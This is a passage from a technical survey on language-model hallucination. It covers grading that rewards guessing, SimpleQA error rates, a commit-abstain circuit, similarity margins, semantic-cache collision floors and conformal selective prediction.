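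A useful system can also avoid hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". They therefore reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. They argue that post-training could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero, although the model would then no longer be calibrated to its training text. It could still report its confidence accurately.

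Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, study an earlier version of the theory, published by Kalai and Vempala in 2024, that does not include prompts. They define a model's "innovation" as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. This framework treats everything in the training data as true, so a model that hallucinates must innovate. Das and Srivastava prove that, with high probability, a model that innovates also hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated.

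The argument assumes that true statements are rare and that nothing in the data makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. Suppose there are a million unseen statements, of which at most 1,000 are true. Each then has at most a 0.1% probability of being true. If a model devotes 10% of its output to unseen statements, at least 9.99% of its output will be false on average. More training data doesn't remove these errors as long as the model devotes the same share of its output to unseen statements. In this example, the corresponding bound in the 2024 paper no longer guarantees any errors once the training data exceeds about 1,000 statements, so it left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination.

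The assumption about unseen statements is very strong because it rules out inference. A Datalog program can derive Ancestor(Alice, Dana), which is absent from its data but follows from its facts and rules. The result by Das and Srivastava therefore applies to models that invent arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, and not to systems that can work out which new statements are true.

### Grading that rewards guessing

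Hallucinations persist even though post-training could remove them, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score, however unsure the model is. An answer with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while declining earns nothing.

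"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user should get 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some problems, which may include hallucinations, should get 5 or 6, so guessing could still earn more than declining.

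The 2026 version illustrates the problem with two OpenAI models and SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The results were as follows (in percent):

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |

o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost a point, o4-mini would score −56.2 and GPT-5-mini −4.8, both below the zero that a model would score by never answering.

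Kalai and colleagues also repeated the test with an instruction to guess when unsure. GPT-5-mini then answered almost everything and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was therefore lower in the first test because it left more questions unanswered, not because it could answer fewer correctly. A test's prompt can likewise state a penalty for errors, so that the model can adjust how readily it answers.

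This evidence shows that scoring by accuracy rewards guessing, but not how much hallucination the reward has caused. Developers also have goals besides accuracy. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini. A direct test of whether the reward causes hallucination would require training otherwise identical models towards different scores, rather than comparing two finished models.

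Kalai and colleagues argue that better models will not make the problem disappear, because some questions will remain unanswerable, such as a birthday that no public source lists. Search engines help, but grading on accuracy still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing. Search may also not help with miscalculations.

Kalai and colleagues concede that their three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude. A model can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant. Sometimes the question is ambiguous. If someone asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones may be accurate but useless to them.

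### Error rates of frontier models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to four frontier models. They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucination. The model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If so, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it declined. The table shows the results in percent, which can be off by about a point because they come from rounded scores:

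| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right with check | Wrong with check | No answer with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

Without the check, between 28% and 47% of all replies were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy but declined a third of the questions. If the scoring deducted one point for each wrong answer, it would move from last place to second, scoring 7, behind Gemini 3 Pro at 43 and ahead of GPT-5 at 5 and Grok 4 at 2.

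The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also removed some right answers, so every model's accuracy fell. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models. For GPT-5, rejecting it would mean accepting 30 more wrong answers per 100 questions to gain seven right ones.

These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because SimpleQA asks about obscure details, such as the years in which a particular man was vice president, and people often ask easier questions. The researchers also used each model's default settings and did not try to equalise costs, so small differences between models mean little. All the models are from 2025, and newer ones may have different rates.

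### Familiar names and the commit-abstain circuit

The explanations so far don't examine a model's internal workings, but other researchers have looked for the parts that determine whether it answers. According to *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), some have found circuits that recognise familiar people, places and things, and hallucinations can result when these circuits misfire. When a name is familiar, these circuits can suppress the reply "I don't know". This is often useful, because a model usually has more information about people who appear often in its training data. But a model may recognise Kalai's name from his many papers without having any information about his birthday.

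Nguyen and colleagues studied the decision to answer in a more general setting. They used ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and three sets of questions. One set contained questions that nobody can answer definitively. The other two required answers based on documents, which lacked the necessary information for some questions.

Before a language model produces its first word, it scores every word or word fragment that could come next. Nguyen and colleagues collected those that begin replies such as "I don't know" or "The context is insufficient", and subtracted the highest score in this group from the highest score among all the rest. They call the difference the commit-abstain margin. If it is positive, the model leans towards answering. The margin's sign matched whether the model answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

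The margin is a sum of contributions from the model's attention heads and the MLP sublayers that process their output. To find which of these components matter, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each one and left the model's weights unchanged. They trained the gates to raise the margin for answerable questions and lower it for unanswerable ones. Then they applied pressure to close all the gates and, separately, to open them.

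Most gates gave way to the pressure. A component is "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open. Together these components form the commit-abstain circuit, which made up between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's components, with a median of 5.2%. Commitment-promoting components tended to come earlier in the network. When the model answered but should have abstained, the margin kept rising until about 90% of the way through the network, then fell, but not far enough for the model to abstain.

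The labels need some caution. A gate closes when its component raises the margin more for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, which isn't obviously the same as promoting abstention. Nguyen and colleagues therefore multiplied the output of each group by up to three and measured the effect. They also trained a small separate network to decide whether to answer, using the circuit's contributions as input. The table gives averages over the ten models, in percent:

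| Condition | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.0 | 29.6 |
| Commitment-promoting components amplified | 21.0 | 41.8 |
| Abstention-promoting components amplified | 41.5 | 19.7 |
| Separate network decides | 12.7 | about 24.5 |

The last figure is not in the paper. It follows from the network's 81.4% accuracy if we assume that half of the questions were answerable, which also fits the figures for the original models.

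Amplifying the components changed behaviour in the direction their labels imply, but it made the models little better at telling the two kinds of question apart. When Nguyen and colleagues amplified the abstention-promoting components, unsupported answers fell by 9.9 percentage points and needless refusals rose by 9.5, which is much like moving a threshold for answering. Amplifying these components a thousandfold still didn't eliminate unsupported answers, whereas amplifying the other components tenfold nearly eliminated needless refusals.

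Removing the abstention-promoting components made the models answer more often, as expected. But removing the commitment-promoting components also made them answer more often, and made their margins much worse at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The commitment-promoting components therefore do more than push the models towards answering.

The separate network made the right decision 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin, and it also did better on two sets of questions absent from its training. Most of the gain came from fewer needless refusals. The share of unanswerable questions that received an answer fell by only about five percentage points, less than the drop from simple amplification.

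### Whether models represent their own ignorance

Nguyen and colleagues describe hallucination as a failure of control rather than of knowledge, because models answer despite internal signals that a question is unanswerable. The margin partly supports this. For a randomly chosen answerable question and a randomly chosen unanswerable one, the answerable question has the higher margin about 81% of the time. Earlier studies they cite also decoded such signals from models' internal states, and changing those states altered whether the models declined to answer.

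Information about whether a question is answerable appears to be spread through much of the model, although the circuit's components carry more of it. As a control, Nguyen and colleagues trained the same kind of network on randomly chosen components from outside the circuit. Its average accuracy was 69.4%, almost the same as that of the model's own margin.

Detecting that a question is unanswerable is also different from detecting that one lacks the answer. A model could learn that questions about the distant future have no definite answer, or detect that a passage never mentions the person in question, without any record of which facts it has learned. The question of Kalai's birthday has an answer, but a model may not have learned it. Nguyen and colleagues didn't study wrong answers to answerable questions, so their results don't show whether the same circuit is involved in those errors.

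The SimpleQA results provide indirect evidence for questions of that kind. GPT-5-mini was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer. When it had to guess, it answered another 62% of the test questions but gained only about six percentage points in accuracy, so roughly 9% of the extra answers were right. Its refusals were therefore far from random, and some information about the limits of its knowledge must have influenced them, even though it still answered many questions wrongly.

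## When a threshold and a measured margin restore soundness

If a system scores its conclusions, its designer can set a threshold and have the system give only the conclusions that score above it. Under one condition, a system that works by similarity is then as sound and complete as Datalog on a given set of queries. In a small domain, the designer can check that condition directly.

### The margin condition

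Take a fixed set of queries, and suppose an exact reasoner has sorted the possible conclusions into supported and unsupported ones. A threshold gives sound answers if every unsupported conclusion scores below it, and complete answers if every supported conclusion scores above it. One threshold can do both only if there is a gap between the two groups. The size of this gap is the margin:

```
margin = lowest supported score − highest unsupported score
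```

If the margin is positive, any threshold inside the gap works. Otherwise the designer must either lose some supported conclusions or accept some unsupported ones. (The commit-abstain margin of Nguyen and colleagues is a different quantity, because it compares two scores within a single question.)

The same similarities can give a positive or a negative margin, depending on how a system combines them. When a prover multiplies similarities, a correct proof that uses five paraphrases scores 0.77, while the false proof that the Eiffel Tower is in Brussels scores 0.8. The margin is −0.03, so no threshold accepts the first and rejects the second. When the prover takes the minimum instead, the correct proof scores 0.95 and the false one still scores 0.8, so the margin is 0.15.

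Measuring the margin requires a closed domain, in which the designer can list every possible query. The biblical genealogy is one, and Shah and Zadrozny computed its ancestor pairs exactly in only 163 seconds. For an embedded version, one would score all 3.9 million pairs, and the margin would be the lowest score of any ancestor pair minus the highest score of any other pair.

Shah and Zadrozny did not measure margins, although one of their experiments would have made it easy. They trained a model on 245 capitals, the countries they belong to and the regions of those countries, and had it infer each capital's region by multiplying two learned matrices. With 489 names in total, there are only 119,805 combinations of a capital and a possible answer to check. But training compared the candidates for each question only with one another, so the scores for Tokyo and Lima did not have to be on a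 common scale.

A random sample of pairs can't reliably replace the full list, because the margin depends on two extreme scores, the lowest supported and the highest unsupported. If ten unsupported pairs in the genealogy scored above the lowest supported one, a random sample of 10,000 unsupported pairs would have only about a 2.6% chance of including any of the ten. A measured margin also stops being valid when the domain grows, since one more person would add 3,945 pairs to check.

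The choice of unsupported queries also matters. Chanin and Hunter (2023), in *Neuro-symbolic Commonsense Social Reasoning*, built a prover that matches social rules to situations and treats two symbols as equal only above a similarity threshold. A threshold near 0.9 on their scale, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.8, worked well. With a higher threshold, the accepted matches were more reliable, but the prover missed more correct ones. For the unsupported cases, they paired each situation with a randomly chosen rule. A rule about birthday presents is easy to reject when the situation is a friendship with an ex's sister. A rule about friendships with an ex's colleagues would be a harder test, but random pairing seldom produces one.

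### Domingos's zero-temperature claim

Domingos proposes to control unsupported inferences with a temperature. Each equation in the program passes its result through a sigmoid, a smooth curve from 0 to 1:

```
σ(x, T) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x/T))
```

As the temperature T falls, the curve steepens towards a step. Domingos writes that setting T to 0 "effectively reduces the Gram matrix to the identity matrix". The Gram matrix lists the similarities between all pairs of objects, and in the identity matrix every object has similarity 1 with itself and 0 with everything else. Reasoning would then be purely deductive. Domingos describes reasoning at sufficiently low temperatures as immune to hallucination.

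For learned embeddings, the formula does not have this effect. Suppose Paris has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.8 with Brussels and 0.1 with an unrelated object. The table shows what the sigmoid makes of these numbers, first as Domingos writes it and then with its midpoint moved to 0.9:

| Similarity | Midpoint 0, T = 0.1 | Midpoint 0, T = 0.01 | Midpoint 0.9, T = 0.1 | Midpoint 0.9, T = 0.01 |
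|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.731 | 1.000 |
| 0.8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.731 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

With the midpoint at 0, all three similarities are above it, so lowering the temperature moves them all towards 1. At temperature zero, the program would treat any two objects with a positive similarity as the same object. With the midpoint at 0.9, only the match of Paris with itself remains.

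A sigmoid at temperature zero is a threshold at its midpoint, which must lie inside the margin. For a finite list of objects whose embeddings all have length one and are all different, a suitable midpoint always exists between the highest similarity of two different objects and 1. The designer still has to measure that highest similarity. Without the restriction on length, an object can be more similar to another object than to itself. For example, the vector (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with itself and 2 with (2, 0.5).

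### What orthonormal embeddings cost

Rocha and colleagues read the claim more charitably. If the Gram matrix equals the identity, the embeddings are orthonormal, and any midpoint strictly between 0 and 1 works. A midpoint of 0 needs one more convention, because σ(0, T) is 1/2 at every temperature. Domingos supplies it by separately defining the step function to be 0 at 0.

Under this reading the claim is correct, but the embeddings no longer encode similarity. Rocha and colleagues point out that they are equivalent to giving each object its own coordinate, apart from a rotation that changes no result. The system can't apply what it has about Brussels to Paris, or what it has about Bruxelles to Brussels, unless someone writes a rule that connects them.

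To keep some reasoning by analogy, Domingos would give each rule its own temperature, with zero for mathematical truths and higher values for rules that accumulate weak evidence. This works as long as the two kinds of rule are not chained together. According to Rocha and colleagues, a result inherits the limits of every fitted component used to derive it. If a high-temperature rule concludes by analogy that Maggie plays the saxophone, a zero-temperature rule that all saxophonists are musicians will validly derive that she is a musician, but from an unsupported premise.

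Needing one dimension for every object also makes the matrices very large. Shah and Zadrozny represented the 14,541 entities of FB15k-237 with 256 numbers each, so the matrix for one relation had 65,536 cells. With orthonormal embeddings, it would have 211 million. Every new entity would also need a new dimension, so every matrix would have to be resized. To avoid this, Rocha and colleagues suggest keeping new names in an external memory or extracting the rules and running them in an ordinary logic engine.

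With fewer dimensions than objects, some similarity between different objects is unavoidable. The squares of all the similarities among N unit vectors in D dimensions add up to at least N²/D. For 14,541 entity vectors in 256 dimensions, the root-mean-square similarity between different entities is therefore at least 0.062, regardless of training. A similarity of that size is far below a threshold of 0.9, but it matters when a system adds similarities together.

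### Summed leakage

Domingos applies the sigmoid to each equation, so the threshold acts on a sum of contributions rather than on individual similarities. Suppose a system stores ten saxophonists as the sum of their vectors. Maggie is not one of them, but she has a similarity of 0.12 with each, so her score is 1.2. A saxophonist unrelated to the other nine scores only 1. No threshold can accept that saxophonist and reject Maggie, even though her similarity to each stored saxophonist is far below 0.9.

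The condition that rules this out concerns totals. Call an item's leakage the sum of its similarities with all the stored items other than itself. A stored item scores 1 plus its leakage, and any other item scores its leakage alone, which gives:

```
margin = 1 + lowest leakage of a stored item
           − highest leakage of an item that is not stored
```

If no similarity is negative, the margin is positive whenever the leakage of every item outside the set is below 1. If similarities can be negative, the margin is positive whenever every leakage lies strictly between −1/2 and 1/2, and a threshold of 1/2 then works.

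These conditions are much stricter than a limit on each pair's similarity. To guarantee a margin from pairwise similarities alone, each non-negative similarity must be below 0.1 for ten stored items and below 0.001 for a thousand. Random vectors do better than this worst case because their similarities partly cancel, but training can give a whole group of related objects positive similarities with one another. If each similarity is 0.062, 17 such neighbours push an item's leakage above 1.

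A designer can avoid summed leakage by applying the threshold to each similarity before adding, so Maggie's ten scores of 0.12 all become 0. The system must then compare her with every saxophonist separately, so it loses the compact storage that was the reason for adding the vectors. The designer can also take the largest similarity instead of the sum, which tensor logic allows, and Maggie then scores 0.12. However, neither method lets several weak pieces of evidence add up to a strong one, which is what Domingos wants high-temperature rules to do.

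### Chains of steps

When a system feeds the result of one step into the next, errors can grow. Rocha and colleagues bound the total error by multiplying each step's own error by the most that later steps can magnify it, then adding the results. The ancestor rule can double an error, because a person's score is the sum of their recorded parents' scores, and both may be wrong. If every step also adds an error of 0.0001, the bound is 0.41 after 12 steps and 0.82 after 13, which exceeds a threshold of 1/2. This is a worst case, but it shows that a margin measured on single steps guarantees little about a long chain.

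Clean-up between steps prevents the growth, provided the margin condition holds at every step. Suppose a pass starts from a table of correct zeros and ones, and leakage changes each score by less than 1/2. The threshold then restores the exact zeros and ones, so the next pass also starts from a correct table. By induction, all 74 passes over the genealogy are sound.

The designer also has to check later passes, because by the end the table holds almost 20 times as many facts as at the start, and each one can contribute to a score even when it doesn't match the query.

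### Semantic caching and the collision floor

Most deployed systems do not have a closed list of queries. One example is a semantic cache, which reuses a language model's earlier answers to save the cost of running it again. The cache embeds each new question, finds the most similar stored question, and returns the stored answer if the similarity reaches a threshold. This works for two phrasings of a question about dogs and honey. But *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) points out that questions about pausing a subscription and cancelling it are also very similar, yet need different answers.

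*A Measure-Theoretic Account of Semantic Caching* (Avdimetaj, 2026) states that a semantic cache makes no errors exactly when it reuses each stored answer only for questions in that answer's "safe set", the set of questions it answers acceptably. The safe set is large for an explanation of how to reset a password but tiny for a customer's current account balance, which changes with the account and the date. A threshold that suits one entry can therefore be far too strict or too loose for the other.

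Some errors remain at any threshold. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Similarity Is Not Validity* that if a question that needs a new answer scores at least as high as one that doesn't, every threshold that accepts the second also accepts the first. Comparing the embeddings in a cleverer way doesn't help if they don't capture the difference between the questions.

Avdimetaj derives a minimum error rate, the "collision floor", from such cases. Suppose that for 1,000 new questions, the nearest stored answer is safe for 700 and unsafe for 300. Of the unsafe ones, 285 have lower similarities, and a high enough threshold removes them. The other 15 are collisions, whose similarities are distributed exactly like those of the safe questions. A stricter threshold that rejects half of the safe questions also rejects about half of the collisions, so the proportion stays the same:

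```
floor = collisions / (collisions + safe questions) = 15 / 715 ≈ 2.1%
```

Unless the cache reuses nothing, at least about 2.1% of the answers it reuses will be wrong. Raising the threshold can increase the share of wrong reuses if collisions are concentrated at the top of the similarity range. Suppose 5 of the 500 reuses with similarities between 0.95 and 0.98 are wrong, as are 10 of the 100 above 0.98. Moving the threshold from 0.95 to 0.98 then raises the share from 2.5% to 10%.

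The proof doesn't establish how common collisions are. Xin and Abouelseoud measured errors on 60,000 chatbot questions and 150,000 web searches. The last column below divides their error rate by the share of questions that the cache answered (all figures are in percent):

| Data | Threshold | Answered from the cache | Wrong reuses, of all questions | Wrong reuses, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
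| Chatbot questions | 0.80 | 99.7 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Chatbot questions | 0.97 | 72.8 | 5.16 | 7.1 |
| Chatbot questions | 0.99 | 36.1 | 2.68 | 7.4 |
| Web searches | 0.80 | 85.6 | 34.3 | 40.1 |
| Web searches | 0.97 | 28.1 | 4.66 | 16.6 |
| Web searches | 0.99 | 10.9 | 1.37 | 12.6 |

For the chatbot questions, raising the threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 halved the number of reused answers but did not reduce the share marked wrong. Most of this apparent collision floor of about 7% comes from the labels. The datasets count a reuse as correct only if both questions belong to the same group, but they sometimes put searches that differ only in word order into different groups.

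Xin and Abouelseoud combined one person's blind judgements with a language model's classification of a larger sample. They estimated that, at similarities of 0.97 or more, 82% of the supposedly wrong reuses of chatbot answers and 88% of those for web searches were acceptable. This correction lowers the share of wrong reuses at a threshold of 0.97 to about 1.3% for chatbot answers and 2.0% for web searches. Any real floor is uncertain, because the estimate relies on only 99 human-labelled pairs across three datasets, but it is probably far lower than the raw figures.

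A different score can lower the floor, because collisions depend on how the model represents the questions. Avdimetaj cites PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs such as "flights from New York to Florida" and the same phrase with the places swapped. Models classified fewer than 40% of these pairs correctly before training on such examples, and 85% afterwards.

### Separate thresholds and changing traffic

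Because safe sets differ in size, *vCache* (2025) proposes that a cache learn a separate threshold for each stored question. The user chooses a maximum error rate, and the cache reuses an answer only when there is enough evidence that the error rate will stay below that limit. In the conference version, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) report up to 12.5 times as many reuses as earlier methods and error rates up to 26 times lower.

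Xin and Abouelseoud benefited much less from their own port of the method. It kept errors far below the limit but answered at most 3.6% of questions from the cache. Each stored question needs at least four observations of its own before the cache can reuse its answer, and observations from similar questions are often split across several entries.

The limit in *vCache* also applies to disagreement with the language model, not to factual errors. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a cache of this kind on tasks where the model was right only 8% to 38% of the time, and 62% to 92% of the reused answers were wrong. The cache accurately repeated the model's answers, much as Datalog correctly derives conclusions from a clerk's mistaken entry.

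Thresholds also go out of date. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) reports that a cache whose threshold was set on earlier questions exceeds its permitted error rate when the questions change. The operator therefore has to keep checking samples of new questions, whereas the genealogist can measure a margin once because the list of people is fixed.

### What too few dimensions cannot separate

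Better training can remove some collisions, but the number of dimensions limits how much any embedding can separate. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) show that the number of dimensions restricts which sets of k documents a search can return as the top k for any query. For example, if three documents are at positions 1, 2 and 3 on a line, the two nearest to a query can be the first and second or the second and third, but never the first and third. If a question is answered by exactly the first and third, no position on the line will retrieve both as the top two. In two dimensions, the documents can form a triangle, and every pair is possible. Weller and colleagues used this idea to build LIMIT, a dataset of very simple queries on which even leading embedding models failed.

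*Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo, 2026) studies comparisons of the form "i is closer to j than to k". A distance threshold can separate an item's matches from its non-matches only if every match is closer to the item than every non-match, so an embedding that gets any of these comparisons wrong has no positive margin.

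They prove that for any D of at least 240, there are sets of comparisons that some embedding in D dimensions satisfies completely, but every embedding with fewer than a certain fraction of D dimensions gets barely more than half of them right, about the same as placing the items at random along a line.

To prove this, Arvanitakis and colleagues choose the comparisons at random. An embedding with D dimensions has enough freedom to satisfy all of them, but a much smaller one has too little to fit them better than chance. Real data are more regular than random comparisons, so the collapse need not occur at ordinary sizes. In experiments they cite, text embeddings lost less than 10% of their performance when researchers removed half of the dimensions at random, and performance fell quickly only after about 90% were gone.

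### The best match and the runner-up

A threshold on the best score ignores how close the other candidates came. If the best match scores 0.85 and the next 0.84, there is little reason to prefer the first, whereas a lead of 0.85 to 0.40 is more convincing. A system can therefore also require a minimum gap between the top two scores.

Image matching is a well-known example. To find the same object in two photographs, a program describes small patches of each image as vectors and matches each patch to the one with the nearest vector in the other image. David Lowe's 2004 paper *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* accepts a match only if its distance is less than 0.8 times the distance to the second-nearest candidate. In Lowe's test against a database of 40,000 patches, this rule removed 90% of the false matches and less than 5% of the correct ones. The distance to the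 second-nearest candidate shows how close a wrong patch can come in that part of the space, so the rule adapts to crowded and sparse regions without a separate threshold for each.

For the test to work, the runner-up must represent a different answer. When there are several pictures of the same object, Lowe takes the second candidate from a different object. In a semantic cache, the two nearest stored questions may be paraphrases with the same answer. The chatbot dataset contains up to 23 paraphrases of a question, so a simple gap test would reject many of the safest reuses. Questions with more than one right answer cause the same problem. For example, Bob's parents would tie if the family program stored both of them.

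The runner-up can also be the right answer. Xin and Abouelseoud looked at web searches whose nearest stored question had a similarity between 0.80 and 0.97 but the wrong answer. In 19% of these cases, at least one of the next four candidates was correct and had a similarity of at least 0.80. A small gap can warn of such cases, but Xin and Abouelseoud used the extra candidates as fallbacks and did not test the gap.

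A large gap between the best match and the next does not prove that the best match is supported. In the nearest-neighbour search for Bob's parent, the wrong fact, Ancestor(Alice, Bob), scored 0.78 and the next candidates scored 0.41. As cosine distances, these are 0.22 and 0.59, a ratio of 0.37, so the match would easily pass Lowe's test. The gap was large because the database lacked the right fact and held only one that resembled it. A threshold of 0.9 on the best score would have rejected "Alice".

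## Abstaining when right and wrong answers score alike

For most questions people ask language models, some wrong answers score higher than some right ones, so no threshold separates the two. A system can still answer when the score is high and abstain when it is low, a policy called selective prediction. It will give some wrong answers and withhold some right ones. Studies of this policy grade answers as right or wrong rather than as supported or unsupported, so a lucky guess counts as a right answer.

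### Error against coverage

Suppose a system has answered ten test questions, with these scores:

```
0.97  right      0.76  right
0.94  right      0.71  wrong
0.91  wrong      0.64  right
0.88  right      0.52  wrong
0.83  right      0.40  wrong
```

The lowest right answer scores 0.64 and the highest wrong one 0.91, so the margin is −0.27. Three possible thresholds give the following results:

| Threshold | Questions answered | Wrong answers given | Error rate among answers given | Right answers withheld |
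|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9 | 3 | 33% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 1 | 17% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 3 | 1 | 33% | 4 |

Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.90 doubles the error rate, because the wrong answer at 0.91 still passes while three right answers no longer do. To avoid every error, the system would have to answer only the two questions with the highest scores and withhold four of its six right answers.

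*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calls the error rate among the answered questions the "selective risk" and plots it against coverage. The area under this curve measures how well the scores rank the answers. In this example, the area is 0.22, the average of the error rates for the top answer, the top two, and so on up to all ten. A perfect ranking would put all four errors at the bottom and give 0.11. No ranking can bring the area to zero, because those errors still count when the system answers every question.

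### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A threshold of 0.75 looks good partly because the designer chose it after seeing these ten results, and it may do worse on new questions. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes that classical selective prediction generally cannot guarantee control of the error rate for every distribution of questions. Conformal risk control, a newer method, offers a guarantee, though for a slightly different quantity.

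The designer first collects n questions with known answers, called the calibration set, and keeps them out of training. The system answers them all and gives each answer a score. For every possible threshold, the designer then counts the questions on which the system would give a wrong answer. Abstentions don't count as errors. The method picks the lowest threshold that satisfies:

```
(wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α
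```

Here α is the highest error rate the user will tolerate. With the ten questions above and an α of 20%, the system can give one wrong answer, since 2/11 is 18% and 3/11 is 27%. The threshold therefore has to be just above 0.71, and the system answers six questions.

The extra 1 in the formula stands for the next question. If that question resembles the ten old ones, it is equally likely to be any of the eleven. Suppose the designer could see all eleven answers and chose the lowest threshold that let at most two errors through. The probability of a wrong answer to the next question would then be at most 2/11. Since the designer can't see the eleventh answer, the formula counts it as an error, which makes the threshold at least as strict as the one chosen with all eleven answers. A stricter threshold can turn answers into abstentions but can't add wrong answers, so the guarantee still holds.

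The guarantee formally requires exchangeability, meaning that the order of the questions carries no information. *Pause and Reflect* (2026), which applies the method to votes among several chains of reasoning, points out that the questions need not be independent. But they do have to come from the same mix. If a company calibrates on questions from its staff and then opens the system to customers, the guarantee no longer applies.

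Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over questions and possible calibration sets, so it doesn't apply to any single answer, even one that scores 0.97. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, also distinguish the probability of giving a wrong answer from the error rate among the answers given. A system that answers 60% of all questions and gets 20% of all questions wrong meets an α of 20%, but a third of its answers are wrong. *Pause and Reflect* notes that a system that always abstains meets any α.

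Other methods provide a guarantee that holds with high probability for the particular calibration set. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) describes learn-then-test, and *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* describes COIN, which limits the error rate among the answers given. For example, a designer might fix a threshold in advance and find that 59 calibration answers pass it, all of them right. If the true error rate were 5% or more, the chance of all 59 being right would be at most 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so the designer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. If one answer is wrong, 93 have to pass for the same confidence. A designer who tries many thresholds and keeps the best one needs a further correction.

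The guarantee also depends on how the designer labels the calibration answers. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* studies systems that translate questions into database queries, where a program can label a query by running it and checking the result. A faulty query can return the right rows by chance, so a certified error rate may be low partly because some faulty queries were labeled correct.

A system can split a long response into claims and delete those with low scores. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) explains how to calibrate such a filter so that the expected loss stays below a chosen limit α. Because deletion can leave a response with little content, the paper proposes shifting the model's probabilities towards responses that are reliable and useful.

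### Scores for language models

Risk control works with any score, even a random one, but a poor score makes the system abstain more often. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-4B, answered 84.9% of multiple-choice science questions with a score based on token probabilities, 77.2% with a trained combination of scores, and 5.0% with a linear classifier trained to predict correctness.

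The token-probability score takes the least extra computation, because the model already computes these probabilities as it writes each token (a word or part of a word). However, the probabilities also reflect uncertainty about wording. For example, a model can split probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", even though both give the same answer.

Asking the model for its confidence also takes little compute, but models are often overconfident in their own answers. A related score, P(True), is the probability the model gives to the word "True" when it is shown its answer and asked whether it is correct. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested self-checks of this kind. On science questions, one model's error rate at 80% coverage was 27.1% with the self-check and 36.9% with the average token probability. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the error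 rate was 39.5% with the self-check and 44.4% with the average token probability. But summing the log-probabilities instead of averaging them gave 37.5%, so the extra query was not worthwhile there.

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and put two answers in the same group if each implied the other. With p as the share of answers in a group, the simplest version of the score is:

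```
semantic entropy = − Σ p ln p      (summed over the groups)
```

If all ten answers mean "Paris", there is one group and the entropy is 0. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. A seven-to-three split between those answers would give an entropy of 0.61. If a model were asked for someone's birthday and gave ten different dates, the entropy would be 2.30.

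Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of models and question sets and measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy that treats every wording as a different answer, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The classifier did even worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. The models date from 2023, and P(True) appeared to improve with model size.

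Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes just "1998". The method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as unreliable. It also requires sampling many extra answers to each question and comparing them.

### Errors that the model repeats

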